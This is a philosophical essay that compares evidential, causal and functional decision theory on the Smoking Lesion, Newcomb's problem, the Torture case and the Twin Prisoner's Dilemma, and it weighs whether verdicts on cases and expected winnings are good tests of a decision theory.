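The defender of parity answered the complaint that the scheme leaves out essential information by proposing a case in which the agent can't get that information. Doctors who examine people's brains after death find a black box, apparently implanted by aliens, with a dial set to A or B. Everyone with the dial at A smoked and got cancer, while everyone with the dial at B did neither. Setting A causes cancer by a simple physical mechanism, and setting B does not. The agent would enjoy smoking but would much rather avoid cancer.

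She doesn't know whether the aliens predicted each person's choice and set the dial to match, or whether the dial causes the choice. She could estimate the probability of each, but the defender of parity dismisses this as a ritual. He thinks anyone who cares only about the outcome will not smoke.

But it is worth doing the calculation for FDT, because it changes what the case shows. Let q be her probability that the aliens predicted her choice by simulating her reasoning. If they did, FDT treats the cancer as depending on her decision, so smoking costs her 1,000,000. If the dial causes the choice, FDT holds the dial fixed and smoking costs nothing. With smoking worth 1,000,

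value of smoking − value of abstaining = 1,000 − q × 1,000,000

So FDT recommends abstaining whenever q is above 0.001. An FDT agent would smoke only if she were almost certain that the aliens were not predicting her, and it is hard to see how she could be.

The judgement that she should abstain therefore doesn't support the parity claim, since a theory that violates the claim also recommends abstaining. To test the claim, we would have to tell the agent that the aliens set each dial at random at birth and that the dial then influences the choice. EDT would still recommend abstaining, and FDT would recommend smoking. But this case is the Smoking Lesion with a machine in place of the lesion, so people will presumably give the same answer they gave to the Smoking Lesion.

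### Changing the choice from outside

The defender of smoking in the original exchange distinguished the two problems by considering what would happen if people's choices were changed from outside. Making two-boxers take one box would make them richer, but making smokers abstain wouldn't make them healthier. He added that the change has to affect every logically connected choice in the same way, so whatever changes the agent's choice from "both" to "one" also changes the choice made by the predictor's simulation of her.

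As we saw earlier, an evidential decision theorist can deny that this is the right question. Another problem is that the result depends on what we change along with the choice. If we change only the physical act, a one-boxer loses 1,000, and CDT is right about both problems. If we change everything that goes with the act, including the lesion, abstainers do better, and EDT is right about both. We get FDT's pair of answers only if we change the logically connected choices and nothing else. So the test is a good way to explain FDT, but someone who doesn't already accept FDT has little reason to run it in this form.

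Yudkowsky and Soares give a related argument, taken from Yudkowsky's earlier work, that starts from CDT. Suppose we offer a CDT agent two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box, and takes effect before the prediction. The other stops her from smoking, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would eagerly accept the first, because it raises her expected winnings from 11,000 to 990,000. She would refuse the second, because it deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. They conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision.

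The agent already has the lesion when she is offered the second commitment, but an earlier offer would be no fairer, because no promise she could make at any age would prevent the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, she could once have caused the million to be in the box by binding herself to take only one box. A causal decision theorist can accept this difference and still recommend taking both boxes, because that opportunity has gone by the time the agent chooses. Under CDT, she should also reject a commitment to one-box if it is offered after the prediction. So the argument shows that the two problems differ, but it doesn't show that the difference should affect what she does now.

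### Whether the brain makes the two cases alike

The defender of parity had another answer to the test. A predictor works from the state of the agent's brain, so if changing her choice changes the prediction, it must do so by changing that state. If we may suppose in Newcomb's problem that her brain would have been different if she had chosen differently, we may suppose the same in the Smoking Lesion, and then she might not have had the lesion.

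His opponent replied that if making people abstain also removed their lesions, the story could not include the claim that abstaining doesn't help. The defender answered that it includes no such claim, which led to the version that his opponent called "quite uninteresting". The defender is right about his own bare scheme. Yudkowsky and Soares do stipulate in their version that the agent can't control whether she has the lesion, but in the causal sense she can't control the prediction in Newcomb's problem either.

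FDT has a better reply. An FDT agent asks, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", not what would follow if she had used a different process. The lesion may help to determine which process she has, but it doesn't depend on what that process concludes, whereas the prediction in Newcomb's problem does. Similarly, a fault in a factory might determine whether a calculator adds or multiplies. If we suppose that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, we should expect other adding machines to show the new total, but we have no reason to think that this calculator came from a different factory.

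Another participant described this as a chain in which the lesion affects the thought process, which produces the choice. A predictor could simulate the thought process or scan people for the lesion. TDT recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates and two if he scans, even if both methods are equally accurate. TDT therefore gives different answers to two versions of Newcomb's problem, just as it does to Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion.

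This seems consistent, but someone who thinks the two problems must be answered alike can still find it uncomfortable. If the lesion is perfectly correlated with smoking, an FDT agent who has it must consider the possibility that she has it and abstains, which the story says never happens. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, she refuses to consider the possibility that she takes both boxes and finds the million, because that never happens. She respects the perfect correlation in Newcomb's problem but ignores the one in the Smoking Lesion, on the grounds that only the first is logical. Her position therefore depends on whether that distinction justifies treating them differently.

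### Whether TDT refutes the claim

The parity claim is about every sensible theory, so one sensible theory that one-boxes and smokes would refute it. When the defender of parity first made the claim, he assumed that TDT was sensible, and therefore suspected that it recommended abstaining. Other participants pointed out that Yudkowsky, who invented the theory, thinks it recommends smoking. The following can't all be true:

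- Every sensible theory gives corresponding answers.
- TDT is sensible.
- TDT recommends one-boxing and smoking.

Nobody in the discussion had a good argument that Yudkowsky had misunderstood his own theory, so the defender had to give up either the parity claim or the assumption that TDT is sensible. He became more confident that TDT was incoherent, or at least arbitrary, because he could see no principled way for an agent to regard herself as responsible for the million but not for the lesion.

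We can't settle this by logic alone. Someone who rejects TDT because it violates the parity claim needs a reason to believe the claim that doesn't assume TDT is wrong, and someone who rejects the claim because of TDT needs a separate reason to think TDT is sensible. But the existence of TDT and FDT does count against the stronger thesis that an agent can't *consistently* one-box and smoke. One participant asked for a proof that TDT contradicts itself, which should be possible if the two problems really are logically equivalent, and nobody produced one. (The unsolved problem of reasoning from impossible suppositions means that nobody has proved the theory consistent in general either.)

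So the charge that TDT is arbitrary matters more than the charge that it is incoherent. The defender of parity would have a stronger case with an example in which TDT's verdict changes because of a difference that plainly shouldn't matter.

### MacAskill's objection from small changes

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives examples of this kind. Suppose that a physical process S, something like the lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes there to be money in the opaque box. Under FDT, the connection is merely statistical, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent looks at S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts the million in that person's box. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because an agent is making a prediction. But it seems arbitrary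 for the recommendation to depend on whether S affects the money through another agent.

There are also cases in between, where the other agent understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it. Or we could start with S and make it slightly more complicated at each step until it became a predictor. At some step FDT would have to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could make such a difference to what we should do.

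One reply to this objection is that FDT distinguishes cases by whether the money depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, not by whether anyone is making predictions. A predictor who checks for S and consults a table of past results is only a link in the causal chain, so FDT still recommends taking two boxes. If the predictor instead uses S to work out how the agent will reason, and follows that reasoning to its conclusion, the money does depend on the procedure's output. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but there could still be a gradual series of predictors between one who uses only the table and one who fully models the agent's reasoning.

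Other replies accept that there is a jump but deny that it is a problem. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to another. CDT has thresholds too. Suppose there is a small probability c that the predictor will wait to see what the agent does before filling the box. Her act then influences the money with probability c, and CDT recommends one box if c × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, which means c is above 0.001. This threshold is not considered a flaw in CDT.

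I don't think these examples fully answer MacAskill. Near the threshold, the traveller's two hotels are almost equally good, and so are the CDT agent's two options, so it hardly matters if they switch slightly too early or late. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing is worse by 1,000 just before the jump. Just after it, one-boxing is better by 979,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate and her prediction depends on the agent's procedure. FDT can avoid this jump only if dependence comes in degrees, so that the advantage of one-boxing grows gradually along the series.

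Yudkowsky and Soares say that the dependence weakens, without disappearing, when the predictor's model is imperfect. A reader of MacAskill's draft suggested how it might weaken in practice. MacAskill had imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Perhaps one Scot in ten grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they think about the boxes. If a Scottish agent who knew the tale had reasoned her way to the other choice, the rest of that tenth might have done so too. Suppose the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who take one box. Then taking one box raises the probability of the million by 0.1, which is worth 100,000, and FDT recommends it. If the predictor instead goes by the majority, a change in one tenth of Scots usually makes no difference, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. This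 sketch is plausible but isn't yet a theory of how to measure dependence.

MacAskill also uses the Scots to argue that FDT recommends two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor can rely on the agent's nationality, her past behaviour, or the fact that the transparent box is her favourite colour, without running anything like her decision procedure. MacAskill reports Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders should accept two-boxing in these cases. He answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the prediction is made.

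But the example is less damaging than it looks. If the agent knows that the predictor goes by nationality, that she is Scottish, and that most Scots take one box, she already knows that the million is there. EDT then recommends taking both boxes too, and by Neal's condition she doesn't face a Newcomb problem. If she doesn't know how the predictor makes his predictions, she should allow some chance that he simulates her. With a 99% accurate simulation, FDT recommends taking one box as long as that chance is above about 0.00102. So the theories disagree only when the agent knows that the predictor uses a trait but can't tell whether she has it.

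In those cases FDT does recommend taking both boxes. To someone who one-boxes only because of the predictor's record, that will seem like a mistake. She then has no obvious reason to treat the lesion differently from the trait, so she should probably accept the parity claim and abstain from smoking.

### Neal's two kinds of predictor

Neal also thinks the right answer depends on how the predictor works, but he reaches this conclusion within CDT. He distinguishes two ways Newcomb's problem could really occur. In one, a *statistical* predictor puts people into categories and uses records of what others in the same category have done. We already have the technology for this, and the predictor can be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in this case, as CDT recommends.

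Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require a predictor who simulates the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, an accurate simulation would itself be conscious. Its experience would be just like the real chooser's, so neither could tell which of them she was. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box.

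It is easy to see why with a simple calculation. Suppose the agent gives probability s to being the simulation, and that in either case she cares about how much money the real chooser receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real chooser, it costs her 1,000. So for CDT the advantage of taking one box is

s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

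With s at 0.5 this is 499,500, and it is positive as long as s is above about 0.001. CDT still treats the past as fixed, but the agent isn't sure that the prediction is in the past.

The argument needs assumptions that one can reject. A simulation that cared only about its own pleasures would have no reason to give up anything for the real chooser. A predictor might also be able to predict someone's choice without creating a conscious copy of her, perhaps by proving something about how she reasons. And Neal acknowledges that some people will say a chooser who may be a simulation isn't facing Newcomb's problem, because the problem is supposed to begin after the prediction.

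If we accept the assumptions, the theories give these verdicts. The agent doesn't know her own trait in the middle column, and can't tell whether she is the simulation in the last:

| | Smoking Lesion | Predictor uses a trait | Predictor simulates her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple EDT | Abstain | One box | One box |
| CDT | Smoke | Both boxes | One box |
| FDT | Smoke | Both boxes | One box |

CDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the agent, and it recommends smoking in the Smoking Lesion. This is the same pair of answers that made TDT look arbitrary, although CDT was supposed to be a clear example of a theory that satisfies the parity claim. So if Neal is right, the parity claim is false of Newcomb's problem in general, and we don't need a new decision theory to show it.

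A narrower version of the parity claim survives. Every theory in the table gives corresponding treatment to the Smoking Lesion and to a Newcomb problem whose predictor uses a trait. We should expect this, because in both cases a fact about the agent produces the correlation and nothing reproduces her reasoning. The defender of parity was right that it makes no difference whether such a fact leads to cancer or to an empty box. On this view, his mistake was to assume that every reliable predictor relies on such a fact without reproducing the agent's reasoning.

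He might reply that he specified a perfect correlation, and that a perfectly reliable trait should be treated the same way as a perfectly reliable simulation. But if Neal is right about what accurate prediction requires, no lesion could match people's considered choices that closely while they deliberated normally. We can still stipulate such a lesion, but then our intuitions about one-boxing may not be a good guide. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and said that we would all take both boxes if the probability were only 0.6. Neal doubts that everyone would. But if people take one box because the predictor is almost certain to be right, they may be responding to the idea that something has followed their thinking in detail, which no ordinary lesion does.

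Neal's CDT and FDT agree throughout the table for different reasons, but they give different recommendations if the agent learns that she is the real chooser and not the simulation. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, because the prediction has already been made. FDT still recommends taking one, because the simulation reached its answer by the same procedure as she does. They also diverge in the case of the malicious predictor, who gives people the lesion if he foresees that they will smoke. If he predicts by conscious simulation, a CDT agent who can't rule out being the simulation should abstain, since her choice may decide whether the real woman gets the lesion. Once she knows that she is the real woman, CDT recommends smoking, while FDT still recommends abstaining.

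## Verdicts on cases as a test of a decision theory

People who argue about the parity claim usually start from a judgement about a particular case, such as "the agent should smoke" or "the agent should take one box". Philosophers often test decision theories the same way. They collect cases where they feel sure what the agent should do, and count it against a theory if it recommends something else.

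In its simplest form, this method treats the judgements as fixed, so one clear counterexample refutes a theory. A more flexible form, *reflective equilibrium*, lets us revise judgements as well as principles. Suppose a woman judges that one should smoke and that one should take one box, and accepts the principle that only an act's effects matter. With an ordinary predictor, these three beliefs conflict. She could give up one-boxing, as most causal decision theorists do, or she could change the principle so that it concerns the effects of a decision procedure. She makes the change that least disrupts her other beliefs, then considers more cases and keeps revising until none of her beliefs conflict. On the usual account, the coherence of her remaining beliefs justifies them.

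### How smoking came to be the right answer

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), a draft of the paper he published in 2007, uses the simple form of the method. In his version of the lesion case, Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. He asks readers to set aside their theories, imagine being Susan, and consider whether they would think themselves irrational for smoking. He thinks she clearly should smoke. He argues that EDT is not the correct theory of rational choice, because it endorses abstaining and the correct theory wouldn't endorse an irrational act. According to Egan, an argument like this converted him and many other philosophers to CDT.

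Other writers have treated smoking as the known answer. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) cites as examples Briggs, who wrote in 2010 that CDT, unlike EDT, yields "the right answer" in the Smoking Lesion, and Demski, who introduced his robots as a problem that CDT solves correctly.

Not everyone shares this judgement. In an online thread called *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant insisted that anyone who wants to win should take one box and not smoke. Another replied that the cases may differ, because a disposition to take both boxes itself costs the agent money, whereas a disposition to smoke is harmless.

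*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* questions the judgement for a different reason. Smoking turned out to cause cancer, and according to the post, probably no one would call it irrational to have quit because of the correlation alone. This seems right, but a causal decision theorist can agree, since people who knew only about the correlation couldn't rule out that smoking caused cancer, whereas Susan can. The example suggests that we should be careful about using our reactions to real smokers as evidence about her case.

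### What a good test case needs

Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken but are dissatisfied with the cases philosophers have used against it. They want a case where EDT makes a plainly unreasonable recommendation that other standard theories don't make. Newcomb's problem meets neither condition, because people still disagree about the right answer and FDT also recommends taking one box.

The Smoking Lesion is a better test in one respect, because CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. But EDT's recommendation to abstain is less clearly unreasonable. A defender of EDT can say that people who find abstaining absurd are imagining an agent who can feel her own craving.

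Isaacs and Levinstein also give a reason not to expect too much from cases. EDT maximises one kind of expected value and CDT maximises another, so each is optimal by its own standard. They think the same is true of any sensible theory, and that people can usually find a fairly natural justification for whatever it recommends. The strongest argument against such a theory would therefore make its *standard* look foolish. They offer a case that they think does this to EDT.

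### The Torture case

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees a red light, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of what happened. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is. Should he pay?

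If John doesn't pay, he should believe to degree 0.9 that he faces torture. If he does pay, there are two possible sequences of lights:

- *Red, then red.* He rigged the second light, so only the first is evidence, and the probability of torture is 0.9.
- *Green, then red.* The two lights point equally strongly in opposite directions, so the probability of torture is 0.5.

He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his credence in torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore better news than not paying. As long as he cares enough about avoiding torture, EDT recommends that he pay.

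We can see what the money buys by imagining 2,000 prisoners, half of whom will go free and half of whom face torture:

| | Nobody pays | Everybody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by those who will go free | 200 | 290 |
| Red lights seen by those who face torture | 1,800 | 1,890 |
| Share seen by those who face torture | 0.900 | 0.867 |

Rigging the device turns 90 green lights red in each group. This makes a red light a slightly less reliable sign of torture, but the captors still torture a thousand people. On these figures, paying lowers John's credence that he will be tortured by about 0.033 and costs him at most $2, so EDT recommends paying if he would give more than about $61 to escape torture.

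CDT recommends that John keep his money, because paying can't change how the coin landed. FDT recommends the same, because his decision procedure can't change it either. The case therefore meets both of Isaacs and Levinstein's conditions if, as they think, John obviously shouldn't pay.

It also avoids some of the usual complaints about such cases. It needs no mysterious predictor, since John only has to know how he himself would behave. Anyone who thinks that forgetting is a failure of rationality can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT in John's case, because the strength of the evidence depends on whether he rigs the device and not on any desire he might notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the same charge against EDT, but less strongly, partly because it needs a predictor.

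They admit that a ratifiability test would probably change EDT's recommendation. Once John had decided to pay whenever he saw red, not paying this time would save him a dollar and needn't change his beliefs about his other choice. But they are sceptical of such tests, chiefly because the tests sometimes rule out every act. As we saw earlier, allowing agents to randomise removes at least some of these problems.

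An EDT agent will also pay to avoid information in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. She knows that once she has seen inside, she will take both boxes whatever she finds. If she doesn't pay, the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she pays, she will stay ignorant, take one box, and can expect to find the million. This may be embarrassing for EDT, but paying at least prevents a later choice that she now thinks would be a mistake, whereas John's payment only spares him bad news and doesn't improve any later choice.

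### What John learns from a red light

The argument depends on an assumption about beliefs about one's own place in the world. When John sees red, he learns something about what is happening *now*. Some philosophers hold that such information should affect his beliefs about the coin only through what it implies about the world as a whole. Isaacs and Levinstein call this view the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this view, all John learns about the world as a whole is that he sees a red light at least once.

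If that is right, EDT does not recommend paying. In our population, 990 of the prisoners who face torture see red at least once, as do 190 of those who will go free. Rigging the device doesn't change these numbers, because only people who have already seen red can rig it. John's credence that he will be tortured is 990/1,180, or about 0.839, whether he pays or not.

Most philosophers who work on such beliefs reject the thesis. It implies, for example, that replacing each green light with the sequence green, green, red and each red light with green, red, red would make the lights worthless as evidence, since John would be certain to see both colours. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid having to assume that the thesis is false by adding a second fair coin, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees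 a dim red light, he learns that the one dim light in his story is red, which is a fact about the world as a whole. His credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does, so EDT again recommends paying.

So the case seems a good objection to simple EDT, and a better one than the lesion case because it requires much less self-ignorance. John has to forget what he saw, but he can know everything about his desires and how he reasons.

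### Cases that count against causal decision theory

CDT gives the intuitive answer about both Susan and John. If it did so in every case, we could test a new theory by checking whether it agreed with CDT. But Egan rejects CDT using the same argument that led him to accept it.

In Egan's Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much rather live in a world without them, but he would rather live in a world with them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

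Suppose that getting rid of psychopaths and surviving is worth 10 to Paul, that dying is worth −90, and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that he is a psychopath,

U(press) = 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100 × p

Paul initially thinks he probably isn't a psychopath (p = 0.05). Pressing the button doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses this figure for both acts. Pressing then has an expected value of 5, and CDT recommends it. But if he decides to press, p rises to, say, 0.95, and he should expect pressing to do him terrible harm, with an expected value of −85.

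In the Smoking Lesion, CDT gives the intuitive answer because it ignores the evidence that Susan's act gives her about whether she has the lesion. Egan points out that the same feature causes the trouble in Paul's case. Ignoring the evidence does Susan no harm, because she is better off smoking whether or not she has the lesion, but Paul's evidence bears on whether pressing the button will help him or kill him.

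Egan finds the same fault in cases about oracles. If an oracle you believe to be infallible predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, it makes sense to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but not to poison your neighbours' dogs to try to avoid the bite. But if you start out unsure what you will do, you may be confident that poisoning the dogs *would* prevent a bite, and CDT can recommend poisoning them.

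He reports that some people don't share his judgement about Murder Lesion, but that almost everyone agrees with him about the button. One successful case is enough for his purposes. He concludes that CDT is false too, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

Defenders of CDT reply that Egan applies it too early. Joyce (2012) argues that Paul should take account of all his evidence before he acts, including evidence from his own inclinations. Pressing then looks worse the more inclined he is to do it, as with shooting in Murder Lesion. Schwarz explains that, under CDT, Paul can't settle on either option, and that one natural response is to recommend indecision instead of an act. With our payoffs, Paul is balanced between the two options when p is 0.1.

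This answers the charge that CDT simply implies that Paul should press. It may not satisfy people who think he clearly shouldn't, because under CDT pressing is no worse at the balance point than leaving the button alone. Ahmed (2010) instead argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if familiar Newcomb-type cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either, and that Egan's cases add nothing new to whatever argument there is against CDT.

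Many people think another example, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, shows more clearly that CDT is wrong. Two agents are exact copies of each other, and each wants as much money as possible for itself. To make the correlation perfect, suppose they are copies of one deterministic computer program, running far apart on identical inputs. Each copy can either cooperate, by giving the other a million dollars, or take a thousand dollars for itself.

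| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take the thousand | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and CDT recommends taking the thousand for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes. But unless one of the computers malfunctions, the copies will choose alike, so each will get either a million dollars or a thousand. If they follow CDT, each will get a thousand.

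Neal's way of getting CDT to take one box doesn't work here, because each copy of the program cares only about its own money. Even a copy that has no idea which one it is gains a thousand dollars by taking both boxes.

We can also apply Isaacs and Levinstein's conditions to CDT. Simple EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, so they don't share CDT's recommendation, which seems plainly unreasonable to many people. The example also has no unexplained predictor whose methods we have to guess. It may therefore be as strong an objection to CDT as Torture is to EDT.

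| | Smoking Lesion | Torture | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple EDT | Abstain | Pay | Cooperate |
| CDT | Smoke | Don't pay | Take the thousand |
| FDT | Smoke | Don't pay | Cooperate |
| Common judgement | Smoke | Don't pay | Cooperate |

FDT matches the common judgement in all three cases. Its advocates often cite such matches in its favour, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares it with CDT on a series of such problems. But FDT's answer to the third case seems good partly because it disagrees with CDT, so agreement with CDT isn't what makes its first two answers good.

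### Whether a verdict is a reason

DiGiovanni argues that testing decision theories by their verdicts on cases works backwards. He imagines a friend who goes to a casino to play a new dice game. The rules are too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but it seems very intuitive to him that he should play, so he concludes that he must have a good chance of winning. He uses his decision to justify his beliefs, rather than the other way around. DiGiovanni admits that the example is exaggerated, but he thinks decision theorists make a similar mistake when they adopt a theory because it recommends what they already wanted to do.

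His argument depends on what a verdict is. To say that someone should do A is to say that she has decisive reasons to do A. If so, those reasons justify the act, and a strong feeling that she should do it isn't a further reason. A reason is something about the situation that makes the act worth choosing. For example, he says that if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A. This seems compelling without an appeal to anything deeper.

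This is not a preference for general principles over particular cases, since a reason can be vague or apply to only one situation. DiGiovanni doesn't think FDT is a good theory just because it is general and precise, even if it also agrees with many of his intuitions about cases.

He does allow that verdicts can help us find reasons. Like most people, he feels strongly that one should smoke in the Smoking Lesion. The reason seems to be that making decisions isn't about managing the news. He feels equally strongly that one should cooperate with one's twin, apparently because it is logically guaranteed that the twin cooperates if and only if one does. But acting on such a guarantee also sounds like managing the news. If he can't explain why it isn't, and the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough, he thinks he may have to accept news management after all.

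FDT's explanation, as DiGiovanni summarizes it, is that you are all the copies of your decision algorithm, so in a sense you do cause your twin to cooperate. He doubts this because he seems to himself to be a human being, not an algorithm. There may be good arguments that he is an algorithm, but he thinks many supporters of FDT accept this view of themselves *because* it gives them the answer they want about the twins. He thinks they should settle what a decision-maker is before deciding what one should do.

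He mentions other arguments that we can assess without first deciding how many of Newcomb's boxes to take. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if physics completely fixes both the past and the future, it is no stranger to see yourself as making a difference to the past than to the future. If this is right, news management looks less objectionable. Wolfgang Spohn argues that someone deliberating in front of the boxes may be finding out what she was committed to all along. Her commitment could have influenced the predictor, so even CDT would recommend taking one box.

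DiGiovanni also objects to reflective equilibrium if the term means that verdicts and principles justify each other. He doesn't object to moving back and forth between them as a practical way to discover reasons, though he would prefer not to call this reflective equilibrium. One reader of the post added that because people have different intuitions, mutual justification seems to imply that there is no fact about which decision theory is correct. The reader thought this possible but didn't want the method to assume it.

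A commenter on the satirical post *VDT* asks what use elaborate decision theories are if asking Claude, a language model, fits our intuitions better. Asking Claude is less elegant than using EDT or CDT, but the commenter wonders how much we should care about that. DiGiovanni can answer that a report of what people would choose doesn't tell us what makes the choice a good one.

It is less clear that we can weigh reasons without relying on verdicts. DiGiovanni's example of a compelling reason, that one should prefer an act that would certainly cause better consequences, favours taking the thousand dollars in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who cooperates has to reject this reason or limit it. Many people conclude that it needs a limit because following it against an exact copy seems absurd. DiGiovanni would want them to find the fault in the reason itself, and perhaps they can. But when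 two reasons are each compelling alone, it is hard to say which should take priority without considering what we would do when they conflict.

His objection is weaker against the Torture case than against most others. Isaacs and Levinstein rely on the judgement that John shouldn't pay, but they also explain what is wrong with paying. The money buys extra red lights but doesn't reduce the number of people the captors torture. Someone with no immediate feeling about the case could still find that explanation convincing.

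### Reasons we cannot yet state

An obvious reply to DiGiovanni is that we may make a strong judgement because of reasons that nobody has yet put into words. We may have a good reason to cooperate with a twin that is neither the evidential one nor FDT's. The judgement is then *evidence* that we would find such a reason if we thought for longer, though it is not itself a reason for acting.

DiGiovanni accepts that verdicts could in principle be evidence of this kind, but he sees little reason to think they are reliable. One way to defend an intuition is to show that we have had plenty of feedback on similar questions. We do have some experience of finding reasons that are easy to state. For example, someone hears about the Smoking Lesion, feels that she should smoke, and soon realises that she objects to managing the news. But the reply concerns reasons that people haven't found even after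 a lot of thought. We would have to remember many past cases where a judgement felt right, nobody could say why for years, and a good reason eventually turned up, and he can't think of many.

Another way would be to test people's guesses directly and find them usually correct. DiGiovanni says well-designed studies of this kind would change his mind, but he hasn't seen anyone cite such a track record in defence of a verdict. He thinks that until someone does, the burden of proof is on those who treat their verdicts as strong evidence.

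DiGiovanni argues that our feelings about reasons don't need to be reliable in the sense that our feelings about verdicts do. Someone who calls it arbitrary to give unequal probabilities to symmetrical outcomes is saying that she finds the arbitrariness unacceptable, not making a prediction. DiGiovanni also thinks that some reasons may need no further support and that others may support one another. In neither case do we have to include verdicts among the reasons.

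This seems to trust reasons too much. Our sense that a reason is compelling may depend on the examples we have in mind. "Don't manage the news" sounds obviously right to someone thinking about Susan, but much less so to someone thinking about the twins. If the examples produce the conviction, the reason is less independent of our verdicts than DiGiovanni's method requires.

His point about feedback still affects how much the judgement that Susan should smoke supports a theory. If people's verdicts on unusual cases are poor evidence of reasons they haven't found, the likelihood ratio of 3 we used earlier is too high. Someone who already rejects EDT because she objects to news management also shouldn't give the judgement full weight as separate evidence, since smoking may seem right to her because of that objection.

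## Expected winnings, dominance and determinacy as tests

Someone who distrusts verdicts on cases may prefer to test a decision theory by its results. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) proposes that we adopt whichever theory is most effective at maximising expected utility, rather than argue about which makes the best metaphysical sense. To help find out which theory that is, he makes FDT compete directly with others in a simulated environment. We still have to decide what counts as a good result, even if this test sounds more objective than consulting our feelings about whether Susan should smoke.

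### Why the one-boxers are rich

David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had begun to taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers win 990,000 on average and two-boxers win 11,000. Both sides can foresee this before anyone plays. If a theory predictably leaves its followers poor, that seems a good reason to reject it.

Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that we assume EDT if we simply argue that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, because "expected return" here means expected value conditional on the act. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose well.

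Causal decision theorists explain the difference in another way. According to Wells, their usual reply comes from Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis and Joyce both endorsed it. They say the predictor decides in advance to reward people who will choose irrationally, so those people's wealth is no sign that they chose well. Schwarz points out in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with 1,000,000 could have had 1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with 1,000 would have had nothing by taking one box. Schwarz says that favoring one-boxing because one-boxers are richer is like advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are richer than those in economy.

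Wells makes the same point with an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but they would have been richer if they had also taken the thousand in the other box, and nobody would infer that one-boxing was wise. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor scans people's brains for some property that one-boxers usually have.

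A one-boxer can answer that she chooses how many boxes to take but not her eye colour. To see whether this helps, we need to specify which people we are comparing.

### Comparing acts and comparing theories

In our example of the Smoking Lesion, abstainers average −206,000 and smokers average −793,000, mainly because fewer abstainers have the lesion. EDT's advice to abstain therefore seems far better if we compare people by what they do. But abstaining doesn't prevent the lesion, just as buying first-class tickets didn't make the passengers rich.

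We could remove this difference by assigning theories to people at random, as clinical trials do with treatments. Half the people in each group would then have the lesion. Suppose nobody tells them about the experiment, so they go on believing the original statistics. The followers of CDT and FDT all smoke and average −499,000. The followers of EDT all abstain and average −500,000, which is lower because they miss the pleasure of smoking and are no healthier.

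In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when we assign the theories. If we assign them before the predictor studies each person, her predictions reflect them, and the one-boxers still win far more. If we assign them after she has filled half of the boxes, and which boxes are full is unrelated to our groups, everyone has the same chance of a million.

| Average result | Smoking Lesion | Newcomb, theories assigned before the prediction | Newcomb, theories assigned after the prediction |
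|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −499,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| EDT | −500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| FDT | −499,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |

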